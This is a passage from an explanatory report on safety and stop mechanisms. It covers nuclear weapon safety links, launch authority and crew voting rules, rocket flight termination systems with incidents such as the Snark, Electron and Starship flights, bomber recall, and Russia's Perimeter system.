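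Such a dependence would be very hard to notice. In 100,000 accidents, each link would fail about a hundred times, but both would fail together only about once. To rule out a shared cause at that level with 95 percent confidence by testing alone, Sandia would have to put about 300,000 weapons through realistic accidents without a double failure.

Designers therefore have to justify the claim of independence by how the parts work. It helps to give the two strong links different inputs and to use a weak link that depends on a melting point. But the designs of two different switches can still rest on the same mistaken assumption about how metal or insulation behaves in a fire, and the burned boards had shown how easily competent engineers made such mistakes. Weaver acknowledges that independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs, but maintains that a properly built system can assure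 the official figures in any type of accident. Drell and colleagues call it physically impossible to confirm such figures for all contingencies, and recommend finding and removing the largest remaining risks. Their position is sounder, because multiplication shows what the design should achieve if its assumptions hold, but does not test those assumptions.

People can also bypass a barrier that the calculation includes. Stevens describes a version of the B61 bomb that stood on alert in Europe under F-4 fighters, which lacked the equipment to send the unique signal in flight. He wanted the ground crew to send it when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead chose to bypass the strong link that the signal operates when the bombs were loaded, so they stood on alert with only one of their two safety features. By the panel's figure for a single link, the chance of that remaining feature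 failing is about one in a thousand.

It took years to fit most weapons with the new devices. The first weapon with the full system entered service in 1977, and in 1990 only 52 percent of the stockpile had it.

### Protection against accidents only

These devices provide safety in the engineers' sense but little security. Donnell defines incompatibility, the principle behind the unique signal, as the use of energy or information "that will not be duplicated inadvertently". A strong link responds to the right signal whoever sends it, so the low odds of producing the signal by chance do not protect against a person who has obtained it.

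Sandia long kept safety devices and PALs separate, but Donnell suggests that fully integrating them could significantly improve a weapon's overall protection. Integration would require care, because if one component served both purposes, its failure could cause both to fail.

In an accident, a weak link makes the weapon safe by failing, an advantage that few stop mechanisms share. Nothing has to detect the fire, send a message or supply power. A rocket's destruct system, by contrast, has to work when needed, so its designers duplicate critical parts. Sandia's engineers had already written into their design principles in 1961 that failures should make a weapon safe rather than arm it. They learned how their components failed only later, when they began to burn them.

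## Two-person rules, launch votes and the power to block a launch

The two-person rule keeps anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon. *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) allows staff to depart from the rule when people or the weapon are in immediate danger, but does not count war exercises as emergencies. Launch procedures for land-based missiles extend the same idea to separate crews in separate bunkers, although the President alone makes the decision that starts the process.

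### From the President to the crew

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows a launch order through the system using public documents and interviews with former officials. The President first has to prove their identity using a card called the "biscuit", which the President or a military aide carries. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes how a duty officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a sequence of letters and the President gives the matching response. President Clinton reportedly lost his card for months, and the FBI recovered President Reagan's from a hospital trash can after the 1981 attempt on his life.

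The command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long. The message specifies the strike plan and launch time, and includes codes to verify the order and unlock the missiles. All this could take as little as a minute.

A Minuteman crew consists of two officers in an underground launch control centre. They open a safe, take out sealed codes and compare them with the ones in the launch order. If the codes match, the officers enter the strike plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys together at the set time. At Delta One, a former control centre, the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. Missiles can leave their silos within two minutes of the order's arrival, and nobody can recall them. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people and about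 15 minutes.

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996), which later editions have replaced, also covered the long periods when a crew had no launch order. One officer could sleep while the other kept watch. Both had to be awake if the blast door was open, if the container with the sealed codes was unlocked, or if anyone else was in the launch control centre. A few senior commanders could visit while one officer slept, but only if they had never seen the Air Force's studies of unauthorized launches and knew none of the current unlock codes.

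### Votes and inhibit commands

A prompt launch requires two votes, and a crew casts one when both its officers turn their keys. The other vote can come from any of the four other crews that share the squadron's 50 missiles, or from an aircraft. Knight-Boyle points out that the missiles would launch even if six of the ten officers refused, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. But because each vote needs both members of a crew, four refusals in four different crews would leave the ground crews with only one vote.

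Under the 1996 rules, at least two centres had to be able to monitor every missile in the squadron and to cancel its launch with an inhibit command. A crew that saw signs of a launch command but had received no authenticated order had no discretion and had to start inhibiting the launch at once.

A lone vote did not take effect immediately. Depending on the version of the system, other crews had at least 30 minutes or at least six hours to notice and cancel it. Presumably the vote counted if nobody cancelled it, since the delay would otherwise have had no purpose. That would have let a sole surviving crew retaliate after the delay if an attack had destroyed the other centres.

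The Air Force required technicians to disable an active missile by hand if it no longer responded to inhibit commands, or if one centre could launch it and no other could block the launch. The missile stayed disabled until the fault was fixed. The Air Force accepted the temporary loss of a working missile rather than keep it on alert without a means of blocking its launch.

Commentators disagree about how much protection the inhibit command gives. In 2024 the physicist Frank von Hippel wrote in Arms Control Today that there was "not a single system" to deal with a mistaken or unauthorized launch. Costlow (2024) replied in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs* that every launch centre and the airborne control system can inhibit a launch, and that manual locks and safing pins add protection. Costlow is right about unauthorized launches. But crews are supposed to inhibit a launch only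 when they have no authenticated order for it, so the command would not stop a launch that the President orders because of a false warning.

### How the rules loosen in war

The voting rules have to allow for an attack that destroys most of a squadron's launch centres. The 1996 rules for a lone remaining centre were different in peacetime and in a crisis. In peacetime, its crew had to get rid of the launch codes and keep only the code for inhibiting a launch. The squadron could then no longer launch from the ground, which was easier to accept when there was no war and aircraft could take over.

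At higher levels of readiness, the lone centre could have its launch codes back, but a second crew had to join the first, and both had to authenticate an order before anyone acted on it. The designers still required two crews but put them in the same room instead of keeping them apart, so both relied on the same receiver and one could put pressure on the other.

Missile crews also answer a prompt every six hours with what amounts to a stand-down order, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. If no answer comes within ten minutes, the missiles start checking for a command from an aircraft. Another centre can answer in the silent crew's place, and no missile launches without a valid order. Without this arrangement, an enemy could disarm a squadron by killing its crews. But it also means that dead or disconnected crews can no longer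 stop the aircraft from commanding the missiles.

Blair and colleagues worry more about what happens after a first, limited strike. The President can release a code that unlocks only the missiles chosen for that strike. But a President who fears losing contact with the forces might also release a universal code that unlocks every missile. Two of the five crews in a squadron could then launch again without another presidential order. If the President later decided to stop, replacing the codes would often take a full day at a missile base, and some submarines would need days or weeks to return to port. Blair and colleagues doubt that any system can combine the flexibility of limited nuclear war with tight control, and would rather rely less on limited strikes.

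### One person at the top

Only the President can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and nobody has a formal veto. The National Security Council adopted this policy in 1948, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024. The President doesn't have to consult anyone and can give the order even if every adviser objects.

Earlier presidents delegated some of this power in advance. Eisenhower, who had no fast and reliable way to reach his forces, allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not contact him in time. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders also called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack. In October 1968, all the advisers who met with President Johnson about these orders urged him to revise them, and he did. The last known advance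 authority, for air defence over North America, ended in 1992. Today's sole authority is therefore largely the result of presidents taking back power they had given to commanders.

If a President unexpectedly ordered a strike, the officers at the command centre would probably slow the process down. General Robert Kehler, a former head of U.S. Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that they should ask for more information and bring in other officials rather than refuse outright. They would also have a legal duty to refuse an illegal order. Kehler thinks it implausible that they would simply obey one, but concedes it is theoretically possible.

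In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly tried to create a veto of his own. President Nixon was drinking heavily and behaving erratically as the Watergate scandal worsened. In Knight-Boyle's account, Schlesinger told military officials to seek approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. Pearls and Irritations, an Australian policy journal, recounts other versions in which Schlesinger asked the Joint Chiefs to check with him before acting on any military order from the President. The Washington Post printed the story on August 22, 1974, after Nixon had resigned, and the historian Gil Troy suspects that Schlesinger leaked it himself.

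According to Knight-Boyle, the officers below Schlesinger would have had no obligation to follow his instruction. The same was true in the last months of President Trump's first term, when General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, advised officers in the nuclear command system to call him if a launch order came. Even if someone had called in time, neither man could have counted on stopping a launch.

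### The case for a second vote

Defenders of sole authority point to speed and civilian control. If an enemy launched a large surprise attack, the President might have less than ten minutes to decide before losing some of the means to respond. A second official whose agreement was required might disagree, be out of reach or be dead. A veto would also let an unelected defense secretary or general block the decision of an elected President. Truman took control of the bomb in August 1945, after the Secretary of War and the Army chief of staff had approved the order to bomb Japan. Knight-Boyle finds little sign that Truman was involved in issuing that order.

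Critics answer that a single person can be ill, unstable or wrong. Reagan later wondered how anyone could apply reason with six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". In a 2023 poll, 61 percent of Americans said sole authority made them somewhat or very uncomfortable.

Most of the recent proposals would add a second vote only for a nuclear first strike, when no incoming missile limits the time to decide. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill in January 2025 that would require Congress to approve a first strike. Representative Scott Peters proposed in May 2025 that the defense secretary certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. In 2017, national security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested that, except under enemy attack, the defense secretary certify that a launch order is valid and the attorney general certify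 that it is legal.

This exception removes much of the objection that a second vote would take too long. It leaves open who decides whether the country is under enemy attack, and the President would have appointed both certifying officials. Giving them a veto might also be unconstitutional. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Staff, worries little about a President who goes mad on an ordinary day and more about one who is erratic during a war. A wartime President could more easily claim the exception, so the second vote would be weakest in the situation Weaver fears most.

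Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best possible arrangement as long as nuclear weapons exist. That seems right for retaliation against an attack in progress but less convincing for a first strike, when there is time for a second opinion. A legal requirement would at least give officers a stronger basis for refusing than a private instruction like Schlesinger's.

### Forty-five minutes without contact

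On October 23, 2010, the launch crews of a squadron at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their missiles, a ninth of the Minuteman III force. Launch centres query the missiles in assigned time slots, and one centre had begun transmitting in the wrong slot. An Air Force spokesman blamed that centre, which he said "didn't wait to take its turn" (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*). Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people speaking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

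The crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the fault. They switched control of all 50 missiles to one centre and soon reconnected all but one centre to the network. General Frank Klotz, who led the command responsible for the missiles, said communications returned once the crews shut down the faulty centre, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*.

Investigators traced the failure to a replacement circuit card that was an eighth of an inch short of being fully seated in its slot. The Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world* reported that the same problem had occurred in 1998 and that the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations made then. One was to lay a straightedge across the cards after replacing any, to check that they were level.

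The Air Force said it never lost the ability to launch the missiles and that nobody could have launched them without authority. An airborne control centre could have taken over from the crews, and the Air Force said other backup systems for security and control had kept working. It still sent security teams to check all 50 sites, which took several hours. John Noonan, a former launch officer quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, called the incident "a big deal". He had seen crews lose contact with a single missile perhaps three or four times in 300 shifts underground.

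Bruce Blair, another former launch officer, argued in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017) that the crews could not have fired the missiles on the President's orders or known whether an enemy was trying to launch them. The Air Force's claim about launching relied on the aircraft, so Blair's argument doesn't contradict it. But the aircraft's ability to launch the missiles did not make up for the crews' inability to monitor them. The 1996 rules generally required technicians to disable a missile by hand when nobody could monitor its status. That is practical for one silo, but visiting 50 took far longer than the outage lasted.

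### Shared errors and valid orders

The squadron had five centres so that each could check the others, but they shared a network, and one loose card cut them all off. Defenders of the American system often compare its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* argues that when one layer failed in past false alarms, another always worked. That is true, but the layers, like a warhead's strong links, have to fail independently.

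People can share faults too. If an officer who thinks independently would catch nine bad orders in ten, two such officers would let one in a hundred through. If the second officer trusts the first half of the time, five or six in a hundred get through, and the second officer stops only half as many bad orders as an independent one would.

A missile officer who wanted to launch without orders would need a crewmate's help and would probably face opposition from other crews. But the U.S. Air Force screens out people who seem less likely to turn their keys when ordered, as well as those who might launch without an order. All ten officers in a squadron receive the same message, and none of them knows why the President sent it. Their agreement confirms that the order is genuine but is almost no evidence of whether it is wise.

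The United States tries to base its attack warnings on independent sensors. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, while ground radars track the missile itself, so one physical effect is unlikely to produce false readings in both. But while the satellites detect a launch almost at once, the radars may take about ten minutes, and the President may have to decide before then.

Hays (2026) reports in *On the Precipice* that Strategic Command now plans to use AI to help people decide faster, while keeping a human "in the loop" for all critical actions. But if everyone in the chain relied on the same AI assessment of an attack, they would all share its mistakes.

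Authentication cannot stop an order that the President gives in good faith because of a false warning. Blair was among the insiders who raised this danger during the Cold War. One of his command-and-control studies was so highly classified that researchers have been unable to find it, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The last people with enough information to question such an order are the senior officers at the command centre and Strategic Command. They must refuse illegal orders, but retaliation against an apparent attack could look lawful to them because they would be relying on the same false warning.

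## Self-destruct systems on test rockets and missiles

Test missiles and space rockets usually carry a flight termination system, but nobody can stop an armed American missile once it has left its silo. The National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000) counts 604 launches from 1988 to November 1999 at the two main American ranges, the Eastern Range at Cape Canaveral in Florida and the Western Range at Vandenberg in California. Safety officers sent 22 destruct commands, or about one for every 27 launches. The command was often unnecessary because the rocket exploded or broke up in the air before the officer could react.

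In the half-century before the Council's report, none of about 4,600 launches at the two ranges had killed or seriously injured a worker or a member of the public. The destruct systems are only part of the reason, since both ranges launch over the ocean.

### From tracking to break-up

Ground radars and cameras track the rocket, which also transmits readings from its own guidance system. Computers use these data to calculate the *predicted impact point*, where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. The safety officer has to watch this point as well as the rocket, because a rocket still over the sea may already be heading for a town.

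If the engines stop, the predicted impact point stays roughly where it is. Thrust moves it, and the longer the rocket still has to fall, the faster the point moves. Suppose a rocket would take 240 seconds to reach the ground, and its engines add 20 metres per second to its horizontal speed every second. Each second of thrust then moves the impact point by

20 m/s × 240 s = 4,800 m

An officer who hesitates for three seconds lets the point move more than 14 kilometres.

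Before launch, analysts draw *destruct lines* on a map between the planned flight path and the people they need to protect. If the predicted impact point reaches a line, the officer ends the flight. The lines must lie well short of the nearest town, because debris spreads and both the officer and the equipment take time to act. But if a line is too near the planned path, wind or a slightly weak engine could push a working rocket's predicted impact point across it, and the officer would end the flight unnecessarily.

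The current federal rule, in eCFR's *Safety criteria*, calls these boundaries flight safety limits. Since March 2026 this rule has governed all commercial launch licences, according to the FAA (2026). Operators must set the limits in advance and allow for time delays, lost tracking data and the chance that the abort system fails. They must also avoid any abort that would endanger the public more than letting the rocket fly on, as an abort might if it dropped debris on a populated area. If a rocket that might later cross a limit is approaching conditions that could disable its abort system, the flight must end while the system still works.

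The officer's display lags slightly behind the rocket. Radar data are noisy, so computers need several seconds of data to estimate the rocket's velocity, and after a sudden turn the displayed impact point may be off by hundreds of feet. At the time of the Council's report, the Eastern Range allowed an error of 100 feet near the launch pad, while the Western Range allowed 1,000. The Council supported relaxing the Eastern Range's standard because even 10 to 15 seconds after lift-off, an exploding rocket scatters debris over many thousands of feet.

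NASA's *Range Flight Safety Requirements* (2018) gives reasons to end a flight besides crossing a line. One is a gross deviation or obviously erratic flight that makes the rocket uncontrollable. The officer may also end the flight when nobody knows where the rocket is, if it could still cross a boundary and ending the flight would reduce the risk.

The officer ends the flight by operating a switch that sends a radio command. Under an older federal rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the system includes everything critical to this command, including the transmitters, their power supply and the air conditioning. NASA requires fully redundant and independent command paths on the ground. The rocket carries at least two command receivers with redundant batteries, so one failed receiver or battery should not block the command.

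NASA also has its programmes consider encrypting the command link. A secure link makes it harder for anyone to block a needed termination and helps prevent unintended ones. According to NASA's standard, any rocket certified to carry people would need a secure link.

The onboard system always cuts the thrust. It may then break up the rocket to disperse the propellant before the propellant reaches the ground, or leave the rocket in one piece to limit the spread of solid debris. Some rockets also carry a wire or cord that starts termination automatically if the stages separate too early.

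### An officer outside the launch team

The safety officers at the two ranges worked for the Air Force commanders who ran them, while the rockets belonged to companies, NASA or other military units. The launch team may have spent years on a satellite and can always hope that the rocket will recover in a few more seconds, whereas the safety officer's job is to protect the public. NASA gives this officer the authority to hold a countdown, abort an operation or terminate a flight.

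The federal rule for commercial launches requires less separation. The operator must appoint a mission director, who gives the final approval to proceed, and a safety official, who may examine every part of the operation and independently monitor whether it follows the safety rules. The safety official has direct access to the mission director, who must make sure all of the official's concerns are addressed. These provisions do not require the two to have different employers. The operator must also decide beforehand who may issue an abort command and give those people direct access to the data they need.

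The tracking also needs to be independent of the rocket's guidance. A guidance error can send a rocket off course without showing up in the guidance data. In March 1990, the guidance data from a Minuteman III missile on a test flight indicated a safe condition while its predicted impact point was rapidly moving away from the planned path. In a 1972 test, a mistake in aligning the guidance before launch made a Minuteman miss its target area by five miles, and the initial error was too small for radar to detect in real time.

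NASA therefore requires at least two independent sources of tracking data, one of which must not rely on any guidance system on the rocket. Guidance data are still useful because they can reveal a failure during stage separation three or four seconds before radar does. The Council recommended accepting them as one of the two sources, provided staff checked them against other tracking data after lift-off.

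The second tracking source mainly prevents rockets from being destroyed unnecessarily. At both ranges, a flight could continue after one source failed, but losing all tracking was reason enough to end it, even if nothing suggested that the rocket was off course. With only one source, the officer could still have protected the public by destroying every rocket whose tracking failed, but sound rockets would have been lost because of faulty radars.

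### One failure in a thousand

US rules require the most reliable grade of flight safety system to have a *design reliability* of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. Roughly, this means engineers must have good grounds for expecting no more than one failure in a thousand uses. The equipment on the rocket and any equipment on the ground must each meet this standard.

Demonstrating this reliability by testing alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row with a complete system, so the rule calls for a combination of design, analysis and testing. As with the strong links in a warhead, engineers test the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole, assuming that the parts fail independently.

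If the equipment on the rocket and on the ground each just met the standard, about two in a thousand destruct commands would fail. At the 1988–1999 rate of one destruct command for every 27 launches, that would mean one failed command in about 14,000 launches. This estimate covers only the failures that the engineers anticipated.

Under the rule, how reliable the system must be depends on *conditional expected casualties*, the average number of people a particular failure would kill or seriously injure if it happened. An operator relying on flight abort needs the higher grade of system if a reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than one casualty per hundred such failures (Federal Register, 2025). Between one per thousand and one per hundred, a "reduced reliability" system is enough. If no foreseeable failure would cause more than one casualty per thousand, the operator can meet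 this part of the rule without flight abort.

### Preset rules in place of an officer

In an autonomous system, sensors on the rocket measure its position and speed, and an on-board computer compares them with limits that people loaded before the launch. If the rocket goes outside these limits, the computer ends the flight without waiting for a command from the ground.

In 2000 the Council described three ways to do this. The computer could check the rocket's heading, compare its position and velocity with the expected values at each moment, or calculate the impact point and apply destruct lines as an officer would. The last is the most complex, but it gives the most leeway to a rocket that is off course and not yet dangerous. The rocket might recover, and even if it did not, it would send back more data about what went wrong. Sea Launch, which flew a Ukrainian and Russian rocket, used a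 simpler system that compared the rocket's angles with stored limits. This system did not meet the American requirement for two independent data sources.

One reason to take the officer out of the decision is speed. When a Titan 34D failed at Vandenberg in April 1986, the first abnormal readings came 8.38 seconds after launch and the destruct command came at 16.38 seconds, according to The Space Review. Most of the debris fell within the launch complex. An eight-second delay could matter much more later in a flight. In the earlier example, the impact point would move about 38 kilometres in that time.

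A fast automatic system can also destroy a rocket that a person would have let fly. Israel's Arrow missile used an automated system for parts of its flight where the permitted path was so narrow that a person might have reacted too slowly. The system destroyed one Arrow during a test, and some people thought a human operator could have avoided this. The Council does not settle the dispute. A narrow path also makes it easier for a working missile to stray outside the permitted limits.

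Cost was the other main reason. Most of the ranges' radars dated from the early 1950s, and the Council expected them to become more expensive to maintain and more likely to fail. Lockheed Martin put the average range cost of an Atlas or Delta launch at about $500,000. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* reports that autonomous systems reduced the number of control-room seats needed and removed the need for about a dozen facilities per launch at Cape Canaveral, which allowed more launches.

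*Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* (Herman, 2017) reports that the first autonomous self-destruct system to fly from the Eastern Range was on a SpaceX Falcon 9 on February 19, 2017. In November 2019, General John Raymond, soon to lead the new Space Force, ordered launch companies at the Eastern and Western Ranges to switch to autonomous systems by October 1, 2025. Defense Daily reported that the older Atlas and Delta rockets had never had them. *Flight Termination System*, a Vandenberg Space Force Base portal for range users, attributes the deadline to resiliency, lower costs and greater capacity. Vandenberg still requires displays for its safety staff on launch day, so people continue to watch the flights.

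The approach also moves much of the safety work to before launch. Someone has to foresee the ways a rocket could go wrong, turn them into rules, and check that the computer applies those rules correctly. At Vandenberg, companies must test each set of mission data against a range of cases. The federal rule requires a separate team to test safety-critical software, and nobody may approve their own work.

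A second computer does not protect against an error in software that both computers run. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) examined the only autonomous system that the Space Force had approved at the time. Several rockets used it or were due to use it, and its core software was meant to be reusable. Sharing software saves work and lets each user benefit from the others' testing, but a fault in the shared core could affect every rocket that uses it.

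### Rockets with people on board

Designers of an autonomous self-destruct system must decide how it responds to a serious fault in itself. It can fail silently, which leaves the rocket flying without protection, or it can destroy the rocket. NASA found that systems for uncrewed rockets generally favour destruction, so for many unrecoverable errors, a single fault in the safety system can end the flight. This makes sense when the rocket carries only cargo and could otherwise fly uncontrolled near a city.

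Triggering a self-destruct system by mistake could kill a rocket's crew, so NASA requires that no single fault can destroy a crewed rocket. Designers must also consider delaying the destruction so that the crew can escape, offering other ways to abort, and letting people monitor the system, command it, or override it to veto the destruction.

These changes protect the crew but can increase the risk to people on the ground. A delay that lets astronauts get away also lets the rocket travel further, and a person with an override may wait too long. NASA says the system's purpose on crewed flights is to protect the public while maximizing the crew's chance of survival. The people who write the rules for each flight have to make this difficult trade-off.

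NASA's 2018 standard suggests that designers of future crewed vehicles avoid the conflict where possible by looking for designs and flight paths that make a termination system unnecessary. If one is needed, it might go only on parts of the vehicle that carry no people. The standard also suggests considering a way to cut the thrust without blowing up the vehicle, which could help the crew survive and still limit where the vehicle comes down.

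### A stop that worked

On May 3, 1986, a Delta rocket carrying the weather satellite GOES-G lifted off from Cape Canaveral. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1986), the main engine began to shut down about 71 seconds into the flight and had stopped by 76 seconds. The rocket went out of control while its solid boosters were still burning. At about 91 seconds, when it was some 8.5 miles up, the range sent the destruct signal. A NOAA photograph caption (1986) confirms that the range safety officer destroyed the rocket.

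Aviation Week (1986) soon reported that investigators were focusing on a faulty relay box as the probable cause of the shutdown. The officer did not need to know the cause, because an uncontrolled rocket still under thrust was reason enough to destroy it. Destroying it also lost very little, since it could no longer deliver its satellite.

### A missile that nobody could stop

The Snark was an early American cruise missile, a pilotless jet aircraft that could carry a nuclear warhead. One took off from Cape Canaveral on December 5, 1956, to fly to the Puerto Rico area and back. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day They Lost the Snark* (2004), it drifted eight miles to the right for every hundred miles it flew, then stopped responding to steering commands.

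When the missile reached Mayaguana Island in the Bahamas, the safety officer was told to terminate the flight. His destruct signals had no effect, and neither did those from stations further along the route. Staff at the last station, on St. Lucia, later described four men marching round the safety console in a "conga line", each taking a turn at sending the signals. Fighter aircraft took off from Puerto Rico too late to catch the missile. It was last seen off the coast of Venezuela, heading for Brazil.

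The Air Force's analysis found that the destruct system could not switch to its emergency battery because the switch depended on the missile's electrical supply, whose voltage had fallen too low. Sending the command from several islands could not help, because every signal relied on the same equipment on board. Later Snarks had a second power circuit.

Nobody seems to know for certain where the missile came down. One report says a farmer in Brazil found it in the early 1980s, and another says hunters found it in the state of Maranhão. The magazine estimates that the Snark had enough fuel for about 2,450 miles, so it could have reached Amapá, further north, but not Maranhão.

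### A sound rocket destroyed by mistake

Rocket Lab launched its first Electron from New Zealand on May 25, 2017. It reached space, but safety officials ended the flight after about four minutes, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, because they had lost reliable tracking data.

That August, Rocket Lab announced that the rocket had been on course. A contractor had failed to turn on error correction in the ground equipment that converted radio signals into position data for the safety officials, so the data they received were badly corrupted. Rocket Lab's own equipment had not suffered the same data loss.

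This stop was wrong, but the officials had good reason to act on the data they had, because continuing would have meant trusting a rocket whose position they could not confirm. The error came from the ground equipment and its configuration. Good data existed, but a second source can prevent a wrong stop only if it reaches the people making the decision in time and they are allowed to rely on it.

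The flight carried no customer's satellite, which limited the loss. Rocket Lab corrected the configuration, and the second Electron reached orbit in January 2018. The company later flew an autonomous self-destruct system on Electron. This system makes its decision without a ground link, but its onboard sensors and software can still be wrong.

### A stop that came late

SpaceX launched its Starship rocket for the first time with both stages on April 20, 2023, from southern Texas. Several engines failed, and the rocket lost altitude and began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico. Its autonomous safety system issued a destruct command, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up, according to Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX.

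SpaceX later reported that all the detonators had fired as expected. The computer had correctly issued the destruct command and it had reached the detonators, but the explosion did not break up the rocket quickly enough. This makes the flight a missed stop, even though the rocket eventually broke up. The breakup happened over water, in an area that people had been told to avoid, and nobody was hurt.

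One of the safety margins in the federal rule requires operators to allow for the time between when a rocket breaks an abort rule and when the safety system is expected to activate. Starship's unexpected delay came after activation, so this margin did not cover it. An analysis that assumes the rocket breaks up promptly could therefore put the destruct lines in the wrong place, even if the sensors, computer and detonators all work.

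The Federal Aviation Administration closed its investigation in September 2023 with a list of 63 corrective actions, including changes to prevent leaks and fires, a stronger launch pad, and more analysis and testing of the safety system. SpaceX said it had improved and requalified the system. On the next flight, in November 2023, the system activated on the upper stage, and the stage broke up. One success is little evidence of whether a system would fail less than once in a thousand uses.

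### What makes an abort dependable

A safety officer can act within seconds largely because analysts have already made the hardest decisions. They can spend months working out how much risk to accept and where the lines should go. During the flight, the officer does not have to weigh the price of a satellite against lives in a town, or argue with the team that built the rocket. This works well for rockets because their position and speed can be measured and used with the laws of motion to calculate where they could land.

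The abort also has to keep working when the rest of the rocket fails. On Starship's first flight, fires cut the connection to the main flight computer, but the safety system still issued its command. A separate command channel is of little use if its last step relies on the equipment it guards against. The Snark's destruct system, for example, had its own battery but needed the missile's failing power supply to switch to it.

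Such dependencies can be hard to see on a drawing, so the ranges test the equipment repeatedly. In 1999 Lockheed Martin estimated that prelaunch tests of the termination system cost about $100,000 per launch. NASA requires checks of the command system before every mission. In flight, the rocket may transmit the state of its receivers and the voltage of its batteries, which can show the officer that the abort system is weakening. After each commercial flight, the operator must look for anything that contradicts its safety analysis and resolve it before the next flight. Even so, component tests did not reveal how long Starship would take to break up.

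All of this is easier because a rocket does not try to avoid being destroyed. If the radar and guidance data agree on its position, a fault would have to affect both in matching ways to mislead the officer.

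## Why bombers can be recalled and armed missiles cannot

Operational missiles, unlike test missiles, carry no self-destruct system, so an order to launch one is final. Bombers can be called back after takeoff, so during the Cold War American commanders could get them off the ground at the first sign of an attack and decide later whether to use them.

The bombers flew under a rule called *positive control*. A crew flew toward its target only as far as a set point, and turned back unless it received a valid order to go on. Karas (2001) records in a Sandia report, *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, that the United States used to keep 30 percent of its bombers on alert at their bases, ready to fly to safety but to deliver their weapons only after further commands. Brown and Lewis write in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which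 ran the bombers and the land-based missiles, also kept some bombers in the air at all times from 1958 through the 1960s.

Under positive control, bombers in flight turn back unless they receive a second order, telling them to attack. After a false alarm, they would have received no such order and returned without doing harm. If an enemy had jammed the radios in a real war, they would also have turned back, which would have been a wrong stop. That risk was tolerable because a bomber needs hours to reach its target, which leaves time to get a message through, and because the missiles did not need a second order.

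Because bombers could be recalled, it was also easier to send them out armed, and some crashed. Brown and Lewis list four B-52 crashes between 1959 and 1966, including those at Goldsboro and Palomares, and report that SAC ended the constant airborne alert after several accidents. President George H. W. Bush took all bombers off daily alert in September 1991. The Soviet Union seems to have avoided this danger. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) finds no indication that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons.

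A missile in flight continues toward its target if it receives no further message. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to Russia. Its engines burn for roughly the first five minutes, and then it coasts. It has no crew and cannot turn round, so an abort would have to destroy it, divert it or disarm its warhead. If missiles followed the bombers' rule and needed a further message to stay armed, an enemy could disarm them by blocking the radio link.

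As a partial safeguard, the United States aims its missiles at the open ocean in peacetime, so that one launched by accident would land there. Brown and Lewis consider this worthwhile but point out that it guards only against an accidental launch, which they think is extremely unlikely. Crews can retarget the missiles within minutes, so this aiming does little to prevent harm from a deliberate launch.

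Soviet planners worried more than American ones about an attack that would kill their leaders before they could order retaliation. The Soviets arranged for launch authority to pass to other people if contact with the leadership was lost.

### What is known about Perimeter

Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, has used memoirs, interviews and a few documents to reconstruct the procedure for Perimeter, also known as the "Dead Hand". The procedure he describes is more complicated than the one in popular accounts, in which a machine would launch Russia's missiles by itself after a nuclear attack.

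In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The national leadership first had to send a *preliminary command*, probably after a conference call between the head of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. This command opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch any missiles. The General Staff then waited for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the leaders could choose not to respond.

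The preliminary command also allowed at least one reserve command post to order a launch on its own. Loss of contact alone was never enough, because the post first had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

Strictly speaking, Perimeter is one of the systems for delivering the launch order. It uses command missiles, which carry radio equipment instead of warheads and transmit the order to the silos as they fly over the country. Surviving missiles would then launch without any action by their crews, so those crews, unlike American ones, could not block the launch by withholding their votes. Brown and Lewis say the project was approved in 1974 and deployed in 1985.

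The first detailed public account of the system was *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a newspaper article based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. The article described a test on November 13, 1984, in which a missile relayed a launch order from a radio station near Moscow to a second missile in Kazakhstan, which then took off for Kamchatka. Blair called the system a doomsday machine, but the article also mentioned a small team that had to carry out certain procedures at the radio station.

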